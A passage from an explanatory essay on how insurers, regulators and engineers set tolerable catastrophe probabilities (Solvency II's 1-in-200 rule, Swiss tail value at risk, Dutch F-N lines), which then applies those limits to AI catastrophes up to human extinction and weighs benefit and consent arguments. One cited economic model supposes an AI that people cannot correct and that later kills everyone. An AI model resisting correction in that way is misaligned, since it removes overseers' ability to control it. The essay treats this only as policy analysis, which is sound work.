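5. It adds up the payments for each event and ranks the results, which gives an exceedance curve.

Suppose a house would cost $400,000 to rebuild and its insurance policy has a $20,000 deductible. If the damage function gives 30 percent for a certain gust, the damage is $120,000 and the insurer pays $100,000.

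At this stage, a good model includes the spread of damage around the average, because the average alone can mislead. Suppose a weaker storm does 5 percent damage on average to ten such houses, or $20,000 each. If every house suffers exactly the average, the deductible absorbs all the losses and the insurer pays nothing. If one house loses half its value and the other nine are untouched, the average is the same but the insurer pays $180,000. *Incorporating Catastrophe Models into the Rating Analysis* (Burtone, 2023) lists this spread among the things the rating agency AM Best checks, along with demand surge, the jump in building costs when thousands of people need repairs at once. Verisk estimates that demand surge could add 23 percent to the cost of a 100-year hurricane in the United States.

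### Average years and bad years

The following insurer is invented and faces only six possible events. To keep the sums simple, at most one can happen in a year.

| Event | Yearly chance | Insurer's loss | Chance × loss | Chance of this loss or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hailstorm | 12% | $20 million | $2.4 million | 20% |
| Severe hailstorm | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 8% |
| Moderate hurricane | 2% | $150 million | $3.0 million | 3% |
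| Severe hurricane | 0.5% | $400 million | $2.0 million | 1% |
| Severe hurricane through a city | 0.3% | $600 million | $1.8 million | 0.5% |
| Major earthquake | 0.2% | $900 million | $1.8 million | 0.2% |

The fourth column adds up to $13.5 million, the average annual loss. The insurer's premiums have to cover this amount, its expenses and a return for its investors. The last column is the exceedance curve. The 1-in-100 loss is $400 million and the 1-in-200 loss is $600 million. Insurers and banks call such a figure value at risk, and the 1-in-200 loss is this insurer's value at risk at the 99.5 percent level.

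Several events can happen in one year, so insurers use two loss curves, one for the largest single event and one for the year's total. In a sample table from Darr and colleagues, the 10-year loss is $3 million for the largest event and $5 million for the whole year. The 1,000-year losses are proportionally closer, at $900 million and $910 million, because a year that bad usually contains one enormous disaster.

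The difference matters most when an insurer buys reinsurance. If the contract pays only for the part of each event's loss above $100 million, an insurer that loses $80 million in each of three storms bears the whole $240 million itself. A contract based on the year's total losses would have paid part of that.

Unlike average losses, 100-year losses from different places can't be added together. Verisk puts the average annual insured loss from natural catastrophes at $124 billion in North America and $171 billion worldwide, and its five regional averages add up to the world figure apart from rounding. Its five regional 100-year losses add up to $694 billion, but its 100-year loss for the world is only $477 billion, because the regions rarely have their worst years together. Reinsurers like to cover places as far apart as Florida and Japan for the same reason.

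### Why the EU chose 1 in 200

The EU's insurance law, Solvency II, has applied since 2016. Its text on EUR-Lex requires an insurer to hold enough capital that "ruin occurs no more often than once in every 200 cases", which means at least a 99.5 percent chance of meeting its obligations over the next 12 months. The capital must cover every major risk to the company, including a fall in share prices, not only natural disasters. Insurers calculate it with a standard formula or, if their supervisor approves, with their own model.

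The figure began as a working hypothesis in 2005. EU officials noted that it roughly matched a BBB credit rating. Bank rules at the time used 1 in 1,000 for losses on loans. The officials thought a stricter limit would protect customers better but make insurers less competitive abroad, and that a looser one would do the reverse. A trial in 24 countries suggested that the industry as a whole already had enough capital, although some small insurers would need more. Like the Americans who settled on the 1 percent flood, the officials chose a number most people could accept rather than calculating the best one.

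A rough calculation suggests why they didn't go much further. Suppose the invented insurer has $600 million of capital and nothing else to pay claims with. It fails only if the earthquake happens, and then $300 million of claims go unpaid. The expected shortfall is 0.002 × $300 million, or $600,000 a year. To survive the earthquake as well, it would need another $300 million of capital. If investors want 6 percent a year more than they could earn safely, the extra capital costs $18 million a year. It would be worth that cost only if the failure did at least about $9 billion of harm, ten times the earthquake claims.

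A survey of 22 member states in the mid-2000s counted about 4,500 insurers. If every one had been exactly at the 0.5 percent limit, about 23 would have failed in an average year.

Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, objects that nobody can measure a 1-in-200 loss. Insurers often have only 10 or 15 years of usable data, and a 15-year record has only a 7 percent chance of including a 200-year event. Statisticians fit a curve to the ordinary years and extend it, but extreme years may follow a different pattern. In Frezal's example, a stock market falls by half. Investors might then panic and drive it down 80 percent, or the authorities might suspend trading and stop the fall. Both outcomes are plausible, and they imply very different 1-in-200 losses.

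This objection is strong where insurers have only a short run of financial data, but weaker for hurricanes and earthquakes, because catastrophe models also use physics and engineering. Frezal's general reply is that causal arguments can't replace observations. But the standard is less untestable than Frezal claims. One insurer's 1-in-200 estimate is almost impossible to check, but a supervisor overseeing thousands of insurers can count how many fail. That count would reveal a large error but could miss a smaller one, because some insurers hold more capital than the minimum.

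### Losses beyond the limit

Value at risk doesn't depend on how bad the worst years are. A second insurer could be identical to the first, except that the earthquake would cost it $6 billion instead of $900 million. Its chance of losing $600 million or more would still be 0.5 percent, so both insurers would have the same 1-in-200 loss.

| | First insurer | Second insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $13.5 million | $23.7 million |
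| 1-in-200 loss | $600 million | $600 million |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | $560 million | $1,580 million |
| Share of earthquake claims that $600 million would pay | 67% | 10% |

The third row is tail value at risk, the measure that Switzerland uses. The worst 1 percent of years for the second insurer consist of the earthquake (0.2 percent), the hurricane through a city (0.3 percent) and the severe hurricane (0.5 percent), so the average is

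(0.2 × 6,000 + 0.3 × 600 + 0.5 × 400) / 1 = 1,580

The Swiss Solvency Test has been in force since 2011. Milliman's *How equivalent are the quantitative aspects of Swiss Solvency Test* lists the test's risk measure as tail value at risk at 99 percent, whereas Solvency II uses value at risk at 99.5 percent. *The Swiss Solvency Test* (2018), a fact sheet from the Swiss regulator FINMA, describes the aim more loosely as surviving a "once-in-a-century" event.

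The Swiss measure isn't always stricter. For the first insurer it gives $560 million, slightly less than the EU's $600 million. If losses followed a bell curve, the two measures would be almost the same, with the EU's at 2.58 standard deviations above the average and the Swiss one at 2.67. They differ widely only when a few very rare events could be far worse than the rest, as with the second insurer. Even with $1,580 million, that company would fail after the earthquake, but its customers would receive 26 percent of their claims instead of 10 percent.

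Many European supervisors wanted to use tail value at risk, but EU officials chose value at risk because it was simpler, banks already used it, and insurers lacked the data to estimate extreme losses properly. The concern about data is partly valid, because tail value at risk depends heavily on those estimates. If the second insurer's earthquake would actually cost $3 billion, its tail value at risk drops to $980 million, and if it would cost $12 billion, the figure rises to $2,780 million. Value at risk stays at $600 million in both cases, but only because it doesn't reflect the size of losses beyond the threshold. The officials did allow insurers with their own models to use another measure if it protected customers equally well.

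Value at risk shares a flaw that Evans and Verlander found in F-N lines: combining two risks can change the result. Suppose two insurers each have a 0.4 percent chance of losing $100 million and no other risk. Each has a 1-in-200 loss of zero, because 0.4 percent is below 0.5 percent. If they merge, the chance of at least one loss is about 0.8 percent, and the 1-in-200 loss rises to $100 million. Conversely, a company could remove a capital requirement by splitting itself in two. Tail value at risk doesn't have this problem.

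### The return periods that rating agencies use

Insurers also have to satisfy rating agencies, because customers and other insurers avoid a company with a poor rating. The agencies look at several points on the curve.

| Agency | Return periods for catastrophe losses |
|---|---|
| AM Best, 2012 | 100 years for hurricanes, 250 for earthquakes |
| AM Best, 2017 | 20, 100, 200 and 250 years, with 500 also modelled |
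| S&P, before November 2023 | 250 years |
| S&P, since November 2023 | 200, 250, 333 and 500 years |

The older AM Best figures come from slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2012), an association of insurance mathematicians. According to a later set from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2017), AM Best uses several levels because a single value at risk gives no information about the tail beyond it. Burtone reports that by 2023 the agency was asking insurers for losses at seven levels, from the 20-year to the 1,000-year event. Using several levels would reveal the second insurer's exposure to extreme losses if one of them lay beyond the 200-year loss, since its 500-year loss is $6 billion.

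S&P Global Ratings' *Insurer Risk-Based Capital Adequacy* (2023) sets four stress levels for an insurer's risks. The strictest is 99.99 percent, or 1 in 10,000, but the longest return period it uses for catastrophe losses is 500 years. This limit seems sensible, since a 10,000-year hurricane loss would depend on the least certain part of the model. Insurance Insider's *S&P finalises new insurer rating criteria* gives the four return periods in the table.

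### What the capital protects

All these return periods are set to protect people who have a claim on the insurer. Solvency II aims to give policyholders reasonable assurance that they will be paid on time. FINMA calls its protection collective, not individual, and doesn't promise that every insurer will survive.

Supervisors can accept a 0.5 percent chance of failure partly because they expect to step in before an insurer runs out of money. Under Solvency II, an insurer whose capital falls below the main requirement comes under growing pressure from its supervisor, and one that falls below a second, lower requirement loses its licence unless it recovers quickly. In Switzerland, FINMA can tell a weak insurer to reduce its risks or transfer its policies to another company. Customers whose policies are transferred have a new insurer, but there is no comparable remedy for a town below a failed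 dam.

An insurer can meet the standard by raising money, buying reinsurance or no longer selling policies in Florida, none of which changes how likely a hurricane is. A similar rule for AI developers would help them pay for a catastrophe without making one less likely.

The solvency standard also does not help people without insurance. Verisk reports that an earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025 caused about $12 billion of economic losses, of which insurers covered less than $100 million. Every insurer involved could have easily passed its solvency test. The floods in central Texas that July killed more than 130 people, and only 2.5 percent of properties in Kerr County had flood insurance.

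Replacing a failed insurer is also much harder if its competitors have failed too. Suppose 100 insurers each have a 1 in 200 chance of failing in a year. If their failures are independent, one company fails about every two years and the others can take over its customers. If they have all insured the same coast, all 100 might fail together once in 200 years. Each company meets the same standard in both cases, so a regulator needs another way to tell the two cases apart.

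### Fixed disaster scenarios

One way to estimate catastrophe losses is to describe a particular disaster and ask every insurer what it would lose. Lloyd's of London, a market where many syndicates sell insurance, has done this since the 1990s with its Realistic Disaster Scenarios, which include a hurricane hitting Miami, an earthquake in California and a large bomb in Manhattan. Every syndicate estimates its losses from the same event, before and after reinsurance, so Lloyd's can add the estimates together.

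Syndicates' 1-in-200 losses don't show how much the whole market could lose in a single event. Suppose two syndicates each have a 1-in-200 loss of $500 million. The market is fairly safe if one loss would come from a Florida hurricane and the other from a Japanese earthquake, but it could lose $1 billion in a day if both would come from the same hurricane. The 1-in-200 figures are identical in both cases, so the market can only distinguish them by asking each syndicate what it would lose in a specified hurricane.

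Regulators in Bermuda, where many reinsurers are based, have the same concern. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *2024 Year End Bermuda Insurance Property and Casualty Market Catastrophe Risk* (2025) cites the market's high concentration of catastrophe risk as a reason for the regulator's stress tests. The regulator also collects exceedance curves. Its *Bermuda Insurance PC Market Stress Testing 2023 Report* (2024) puts the average insurer's modelled loss from Atlantic hurricanes, before reinsurance, at $930 million for a 50-year event and as much as $1.76 billion for a 1,000-year event. The loss less than doubles for an event 20 times rarer, probably in part because reinsurance contracts cap what the seller pays.

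Scenarios are also useful when nobody trusts the probabilities. AM Best's *The Critical Function of Stress Testing* (2024) includes terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks among its examples. It also shows how a stress can change a rating. A sample insurer's capital score at the 1-in-200 level falls from 23 to −1, so the insurer no longer has enough capital for a loss of that size.

But a scenario doesn't show how much capital is enough, because preparing for every imaginable disaster would take unlimited capital. It can also miss an insurer's real weakness. A company that insures only Australian farms would do very well in all three of the Lloyd's scenarios above. EU officials considered basing capital requirements on scenarios alone and decided the results would depend too much on who wrote the scenarios.

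The Swiss test combines the two methods, and Milliman lists extreme scenarios as one of the test's components. Suppose a regulator gives the first invented insurer a new scenario, a $2 billion cyberattack with a yearly chance of 0.1 percent. The insurer's tail value at risk, the Swiss measure, rises from $560 million to $720 million, but its 1-in-200 loss, the EU measure, stays at $600 million. Adding scenarios to a probability model therefore works better with the Swiss measure than with the EU one.

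### How the models have done

Hurricane Andrew hit southern Florida in August 1992 and cost insurers about $15.5 billion, far more than any hurricane before it. Around a dozen insurers failed. Most of the industry had based prices on past claims, but few severe hurricanes had hit that coast for decades, while people kept building there. Catastrophe models already existed, but few insurers relied on them. Within hours of the storm, the modelling firm AIR, now part of Verisk, estimated that losses could exceed $13 billion. Many insurers thought this was absurd, but models became standard after the claims came in.

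Hurricane Andrew was a good test of the damage functions, because AIR knew the storm's path and had to estimate the damage. It was a much weaker test of whether the models had the right probabilities.

A different test uses recent years. The table compares the average annual loss in each edition of Verisk's report with the large insured losses that Darr and colleagues record for that year.

| Year | Verisk's average at the time | Actual losses |
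|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $87 billion | $131 billion |
| 2022 | $100 billion | $147 billion |
| 2023 | $109 billion | $104 billion |
| 2024 | $120 billion | $147 billion |
| 2025 | $152 billion | $109 billion |

Over the five years, actual losses were about 12 percent higher than the modelled averages. The comparison is rough, because the actual losses include those from the war in Ukraine and from some disasters that Verisk doesn't model. Verisk says its models cover the kinds of event that caused 94 percent of insured losses from 2016 to 2025.

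Catastrophes cost insurers more than $100 billion in 2025, including about $40 billion from the California wildfires, even though no hurricane made landfall in the continental United States. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* reports that 20 large reinsurers had catastrophe losses of $14.5 billion that year, below both their $21.5 billion budget and the level expected once in five years. Global losses were $47 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with a modelled average of $171 billion for the full year, but most of the Atlantic hurricane season falls in the second half.

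Verisk says the 2025 losses fell within its modelled range. This is a very easy test to pass, since the range comes from 100,000 simulated years. Verisk's latest modelled average is also well above recent losses, which averaged $139 billion a year from 2021 to 2025 even after adjusting for inflation and growth in property. This doesn't prove that the estimate is too high, because a long-run average can depend on a few terrible years, as it does for the invented insurer, which has no losses in 80 percent of years.

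The changes in the estimates are more troubling. Verisk's estimate of the average annual loss nearly doubled between 2021 and 2026. Growth in property value, at about 7 percent a year, would have raised it only from $87 billion to about $122 billion. The rest of the increase came from revised methods, newly modelled regions and other changes, including hurricane rates that reflect warmer seas. A year with $309 billion of losses is a 20-year event in the 2026 edition but was rarer than a 100-year event in the 2021 edition. Even if that loss is scaled down for property growth, it would have been much rarer than a 20-year event under the older model. An insurer that prepared for a 200-year loss in 2021 may therefore have prepared for a much more common one.

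Darr and colleagues say catastrophe models don't reflect current risk, although they still think the models are useful. Modellers update hurricane models about every two years and most others less often. The science of severe thunderstorms is particularly young, yet thunderstorms in the United States now cause about 43 percent of global insured losses. Burtone says AM Best is sceptical partly because some model results haven't matched actual losses, so the agency checks a model's record and asks what historical storms would cost the insurer today.

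Such checks can find errors in the estimates for common events, but they reveal little about errors in the estimate of the 1-in-200 loss. If that estimate is right, the insurer has a 97.5 percent chance of going five years without a loss that large. If such losses are actually twice as common, the chance is still 95 percent.

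## What these rules give when applied to an AI catastrophe

For an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, the rules for dikes, dams, chemical plants and insurers would allow a yearly chance of anywhere from 1 in 200 to 1 in 64 billion trillion, depending on the rule. This spread is unsurprising, since the rules weren't written with human extinction in mind. The calculations still show what each rule protects and which rules only make sense for a local disaster.

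### Three catastrophes under four rules

We apply the rules to three AI catastrophes: one that kills 1,000 people, one that kills 1 million, and one that kills all 8 billion people alive. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each is the only one that can happen.

The usual dam limit is 0.001 expected deaths a year, so the highest acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe in any year is 0.001 divided by the number of people it would kill. That gives 1 in a million for 1,000 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1 million deaths. For a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, it gives 0.001 / 8 billion = 1.25 × 10⁻¹³, or 1 in 8 trillion.

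The Dutch line for hazardous installations, such as chemical plants, is F = 0.001/N². This gives a limit of 1 in a billion at 1,000 deaths and about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ at 8 billion deaths.

Dutch flood law limits each person's yearly chance of dying to 1 in 100,000. If the victims of an AI catastrophe are a random sample of the world's population, a given person's chance of being among them is N / 8 billion. The catastrophe's yearly frequency p must then satisfy

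p ≤ 0.00001 × 8 billion / N

The rule would allow 80 catastrophes a year that each kill 1,000 people. For catastrophes that kill 1 million, the limit would be 0.08 a year, or one every 12.5 years. For one that kills everyone, it would be a 1 in 100,000 chance per year.

The European insurers' limit of 1 in 200 doesn't depend on the number of deaths at all.

| Rule | 1,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | 8 billion deaths |
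|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Individual limit of 1 in 100,000 | Up to 80 times a year | 8% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.001 expected deaths a year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 8 trillion |
| Dutch industrial line | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 quadrillion | 1 in 64 billion trillion |

The third row extends the dam limit past 1,000 deaths. The Bureau of Reclamation stops tightening its guideline at that point, for budget reasons that have little to do with AI. If we applied the guideline literally, all three columns would show a limit of 1 in a million per year, which for extinction means 8,000 expected deaths a year.

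### Why the answers differ so much

Each rule holds a different quantity constant. The insurance rule fixes the chance that a company runs out of money. The individual limit fixes each person's risk, which comes to 80,000 expected deaths a year across 8 billion people. The dam limit fixes expected deaths at 0.001 a year, 80 million times fewer. The Dutch line fixes the frequency of a disaster multiplied by the square of its deaths, so the allowed frequency falls much faster than under the other rules as the number of deaths rises.

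The individual limit is loose because it is the same whether people die separately or together. TU Delft calculates that an extra 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of death shortens a person's life expectancy by 11 days. A yearly extinction risk of that size would shorten each person's life expectancy by the same 11 days as a hazard that killed people one at a time. The result also depends on the victims being random. If the 1,000 deaths always occurred in one town of 10,000 people, each resident would have a one in ten chance of dying in the catastrophe, and the limit on the catastrophe's probability would be 1 in 10,000 a year.

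The dam limit is strict partly because it applies to each dam separately. The United States has about 16,000 high-hazard dams, and if each were at the limit of 0.001 expected deaths a year, the total would be 16. Applying that total to the whole AI industry gives a limit on the annual probability of extinction of 16 / 8 billion people, or 1 in 500 million, which is 16,000 times looser than the figure in the table. It isn't obvious whether the AI industry should be treated like one dam or like all of them together.

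The constant in the Dutch line contains a division of this kind. TU Delft derives it from a national limit that a Dutch technical committee proposed for any hazardous activity:

expected deaths + 3 × standard deviation ≤ 100β

Here β is a policy factor, which is smaller for risks that people don't choose. If an accident that kills N people has a small yearly chance p at each of M independent sites, the standard deviation of the yearly deaths is about N√(pM), and the expected deaths are negligible beside it. Solving for p gives

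p ≤ (100β / 3N)² / M

With β = 0.03 and 1,000 installations, this is exactly 0.001/N². N is squared because the committee limited the standard deviation, which is much larger than the average for rare disasters.

If AI were a single source of risk instead of one of 1,000, the constant would be 1 and the limit for extinction would rise to about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰. That is still absurdly small, so the steepness of the line matters much more than the constant. Dutch authorities treat the line as a reference. They can approve a plant above it if they give reasons, and they must also justify the risk from a plant below it.

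### Where the rules stop working

Nobody could show that an AI system meets a limit of 1 in 64 billion trillion. The dam committee in New South Wales doubted estimates below 1 in 100,000, and an event at this limit would happen about once in several trillion times the age of the universe. In practice, the limit would ban anything that could arguably lead to extinction.

F-N limits are based on the assumption that most people survive an accident and can respond to it, but extinction would leave nobody to respond. After an explosion at a chemical plant, the rest of the country treats the injured, rebuilds the town and rewrites the rules, as American officials did after the Teton Dam failure.

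In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which examines whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) asks whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. On the Dutch line, going from 7.9 billion deaths to 8 billion lowers the acceptable probability by only about 2.5 percent. Anyone who thinks the loss of all future generations matters would want it to fall much more.

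Van Dantzig's formula has a different problem. Its best flood probability is the yearly cost of more safety divided by the damage, so it needs a price for both. Dutch households' answers implied about €7 million for each death prevented, which makes 8 billion deaths worth €56 quadrillion. Nobody knows what AI safety costs, but suppose that each €1 trillion spent on it divides the yearly chance of extinction by 2.7 (the mathematical constant e, which keeps the formula simple). At 4 percent interest, €1 trillion costs €40 billion a year, and the best probability is

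40 billion / 56 quadrillion ≈ 0.0000007

or about 1 in 1.4 million a year.

That looks like a usable standard, but it depends on whether future people are counted. Kent roughly estimates that 10¹⁷ people could live in the future if humanity lasted another billion years at about its present size. That is around ten million times as many as are alive now, and counting them equally lowers the best probability to 1 in 14 trillion. As the damage grows without bound, the best probability falls to zero and no amount of spending is enough.

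ALARP has the same difficulty. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply safety engineering methods to AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They observe that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem to have infinite severity. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because a developer could still release a system once the cost of reducing risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

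If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, so no cost is ever disproportionate. Expected loss also can't be used to compare options. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction and withholding it leaves a 1 in a billion chance from some other cause. The expected loss is infinite either way, although withholding it is plainly safer.

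ALARP can be applied again if the harm from extinction has a finite value. At €56 quadrillion, lowering the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in a billion is worth €56 million a year, and a developer might have to spend several times that. With Kent's future generations included, the same reduction is worth €560 trillion a year, more than the whole world economy produces. ALARP can still rule out leaving a cheap safeguard unused, since this doesn't require a precise value for the harm, but it can't identify the point at which an AI company has done enough.

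### A model, a developer, a country or the world

A limit also needs a unit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours into one per 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single plane. With 10,000 planes in the air at all times, the same limit would allow about one failure every 11 years. Because the limit is set per hour of flight, the total risk it allows grows with traffic.

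A limit on each AI model would have the same weakness. Suppose each model is allowed a 1 in 200,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If 20 developers run four models each, the permitted worldwide chance is about 80 in 200,000, or 1 in 2,500. A company could also double its allowance by splitting one product into two.

A worldwide limit avoids this, but someone then has to divide it. Suppose governments agree on 1 in 10,000 a year for the whole world and divide it equally among 20 developers. If the developers' failures are independent and each has the same chance p, then

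1 − (1 − p)^20 = 0.0001

and p is about 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000 a year for each developer.

The developers may not be independent, because they use similar training methods and could all miss the same flaw. In the extreme case, one shared flaw would make all 20 fail together and nothing else could cause a catastrophe. The worldwide chance would then equal each developer's own chance, and every developer could have the full 1 in 10,000. If half of each developer's risk came from the shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the worldwide chance would be about

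20 × p/2 + p/2 = 10.5p

and each developer's limit would be about 1 in 105,000.

Relying on shared causes is dangerous, even though they seem to justify looser limits. If a regulator gave every developer a limit of 1 in 10,000 and their failures turned out to be independent, the worldwide chance would be 0.2 percent, 20 times the target. A limit of 1 in 200,000 each meets the target whether or not the failures are independent, because the chance that at least one developer fails cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances.

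For disasters short of extinction, shared causes also make the worst case worse. Suppose each of 20 developers has a 1 in 200,000 chance per year of a failure that kills 1 million people. If the failures are independent, the world has about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of losing 1 million people. If they always happen together, it has a 1 in 200,000 chance per year of losing 20 million. Expected deaths are 100 a year in both cases, so they score the same on the dam agencies' measure. The second case is worse by the Dutch line, which requires a disaster with 20 times the deaths to be 400 times rarer, because this one is only 20 times rarer.

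Under equal shares, each of 20 developers would have to halve its risk if another 20 entered the market, even if it had done nothing wrong. Equal shares also leave out risks that belong to no single developer, such as harm from the interaction of two companies' systems. A regulator could reserve part of the total for these, much as Dutch engineers allot part of a dike's limit to piping. Reserving half would leave each of the original 20 developers with a limit of 1 in 400,000.

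Developers' current practice makes the total risk hard to see. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that many developers assess how much risk a model adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model or their own previous one. The baseline moves with every release. If each new model may be 10 percent riskier than the last, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6 without any of them breaking the rule.

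National limits are also flawed because most of the victims of a global catastrophe would be foreigners. In the example with €1 trillion steps, the best probability for the world was 1 in 1.4 million. A country with 4 percent of the world's people that counted only its own losses would get 1 in 56,000. A company worth €1 trillion that counted only its own value would get 1 in 25. That last figure overstates the risk the company would accept, since its executives presumably want to live, but it shows how far a company's interests can diverge from everyone else's.

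### Limits that people have proposed

A few people have proposed a number for the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, gave one in December 2025 in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he put the risk that humanity would accept at closer to 1 in 100 million a year, reasoning that AI should pose no more risk than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards.

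The asteroid figure is fairly well founded. Kent cites an estimate that a 10-kilometre asteroid has a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting the Earth each year. Since some people might survive the impact, Kent puts the natural risk of extinction at between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million a year. Physicists and officials discussed an "asteroid test" of this kind for colliders more than 20 years ago.

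Kent doubts that it is a good test. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year couldn't defend itself by pointing out that far more people die naturally. People may also be able to deflect asteroids, so they may not have to accept the natural risk. These objections seem right. The main advantage of Russell's limit is that people can understand it, but it would still amount to 80 expected deaths a year, 80,000 times the dam limit.

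Kent's own figure comes from British rules on radioactive waste, under which operators had to keep reducing a risk until it was below 1 in a million a year for the people most exposed. A typical accident might kill about five people, so the limit allows about 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Dividing by the 6 billion people then alive gives an annual extinction risk of roughly 10⁻¹⁵, or 1 in a quadrillion. Counting future generations lowers this to 10⁻²². Kent was writing about colliders but thinks the argument applies to other extinction risks.

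*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* considers less extreme harms. One of its examples is a limit of 10 percent a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The example shows how a developer could describe severity in words and still put a number on the probability. It would be lax as an actual limit, since a 10 percent chance each year means a 65 percent chance over a decade.

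| Source | Event | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Extinction from AI | About 1 in 100 million a year | Asteroids and other background risks |
| Kent | Extinction from an experiment | Well below 1 in a quadrillion a year | British radiation rules |
| Arthur Compton | Igniting the atmosphere | 3 in a million, once | Personal judgement |
| *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | AI-enabled damage to critical infrastructure | 10% a year | Example only |

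Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly would have stopped the first bomb test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above 3 in a million. Kent can't see how any calculation could have produced that number, and the physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made it up. The figure is still informative as a record of what one senior scientist considered tolerable during a world war.

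*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares Compton's figure with a 2023 survey in which AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. MIRI favours halting the development of superintelligence. The article's author, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, concedes that the survey concerns a whole field while industrial limits apply to one project for one year. Spreading 5 percent evenly over 50 years gives about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is still 100,000 times Russell's limit.

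### Whether the benefits justify more risk

None of these limits accounts for what people would gain from AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks counting those gains would change the answer completely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might cure most of what kills them.

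Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. With a successful superintelligence they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. If launching it carries a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

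The 97 percent figure depends heavily on how much people value the distant future. With a 3 percent yearly discount rate, the 40 years are worth about 18 years today and the 1,400 years only about 33, so the break-even risk falls to 44 percent. The model also compares launching now only with never launching, although developers could wait and make the system safer. In Bostrom's later models, which include the option to wait, the best choice is often a delay of a few years.

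About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. If AI would prevent all those deaths and only people alive today count, delaying it by a year saves lives on balance only if the delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. But if Kent's 10¹⁷ future people count equally, a reduction of less than 1 in a billion is enough to justify the delay. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether people who don't yet exist count. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out, but in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he would not endorse that view as the correct one overall.

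The kind of benefit matters as well. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs extinction against faster economic growth, and its results are much more cautious. In its main scenario, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, but an extra euro is worth only about a third as much to someone who becomes twice as rich. The scenario also includes a 0.003 percent chance of immediate extinction, plus a chance that people can't correct the AI and it kills everyone 50 years later. AI is worth developing only if that second chance is below 1.2 percent. To avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, people should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year.

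So wealth alone justifies only a small risk, and the case for a large one depends on AI greatly extending life. *A simple model of AI deployment risk* arrives at an intermediate level of risk, finding that a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity and that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival would accept more.

Even on Bostrom's assumptions, a high break-even risk doesn't make every risk below it acceptable. A patient who would accept a 20 percent chance of dying in surgery still wants the surgeon to wash their hands. Similarly, large benefits from AI don't justify a developer skipping a precaution that would reduce the danger and preserve those benefits. The size of the benefits matters most when safety requires a long delay or giving up the technology.

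Kent instead answers the benefits argument by counting expected deaths. One safety analysis put the chance that a collider would destroy the Earth at below 2 in 100 million over ten years. With 6 billion people alive, that limit still allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that any government would have approved the collider, whatever its scientific value, if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The comparison is fair for a physics experiment but less decisive for a technology that might save millions of lives, since governments do approve medicines and roads that are certain to kill some people.

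### Consent, and who decides

People accept much higher risks when they choose them. The Dutch committee accounts for this with a policy factor β, setting the limit on individual risk at β × 1 in 10,000 a year. For an event that kills everyone, each person's risk equals the chance of the event, so the same limit applies to the event's annual probability.

| Activity | β | Limit if everyone would die |
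|---|---|---|
| Mountain climbing, voluntary | 100 | 1 in 100 a year |
| Driving a car, neutral | 1 | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Flooding, involuntary with some benefit | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Living near a factory, involuntary with no benefit | 0.01 | 1 in 1 million a year |

The risk of extinction from AI seems most like flood risk, because many people benefit from AI but nobody can opt out of the danger. Astronauts know the odds and want to go, and even for them, NASA's limit is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, according to MIRI's article. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Bostrom's surgery patient might accept those odds, but would be consenting to risk only one life.

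Haggstrom's main complaint in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Haggstrom asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Haggstrom also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model assumes, and thinks hardly anyone would accept even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life.

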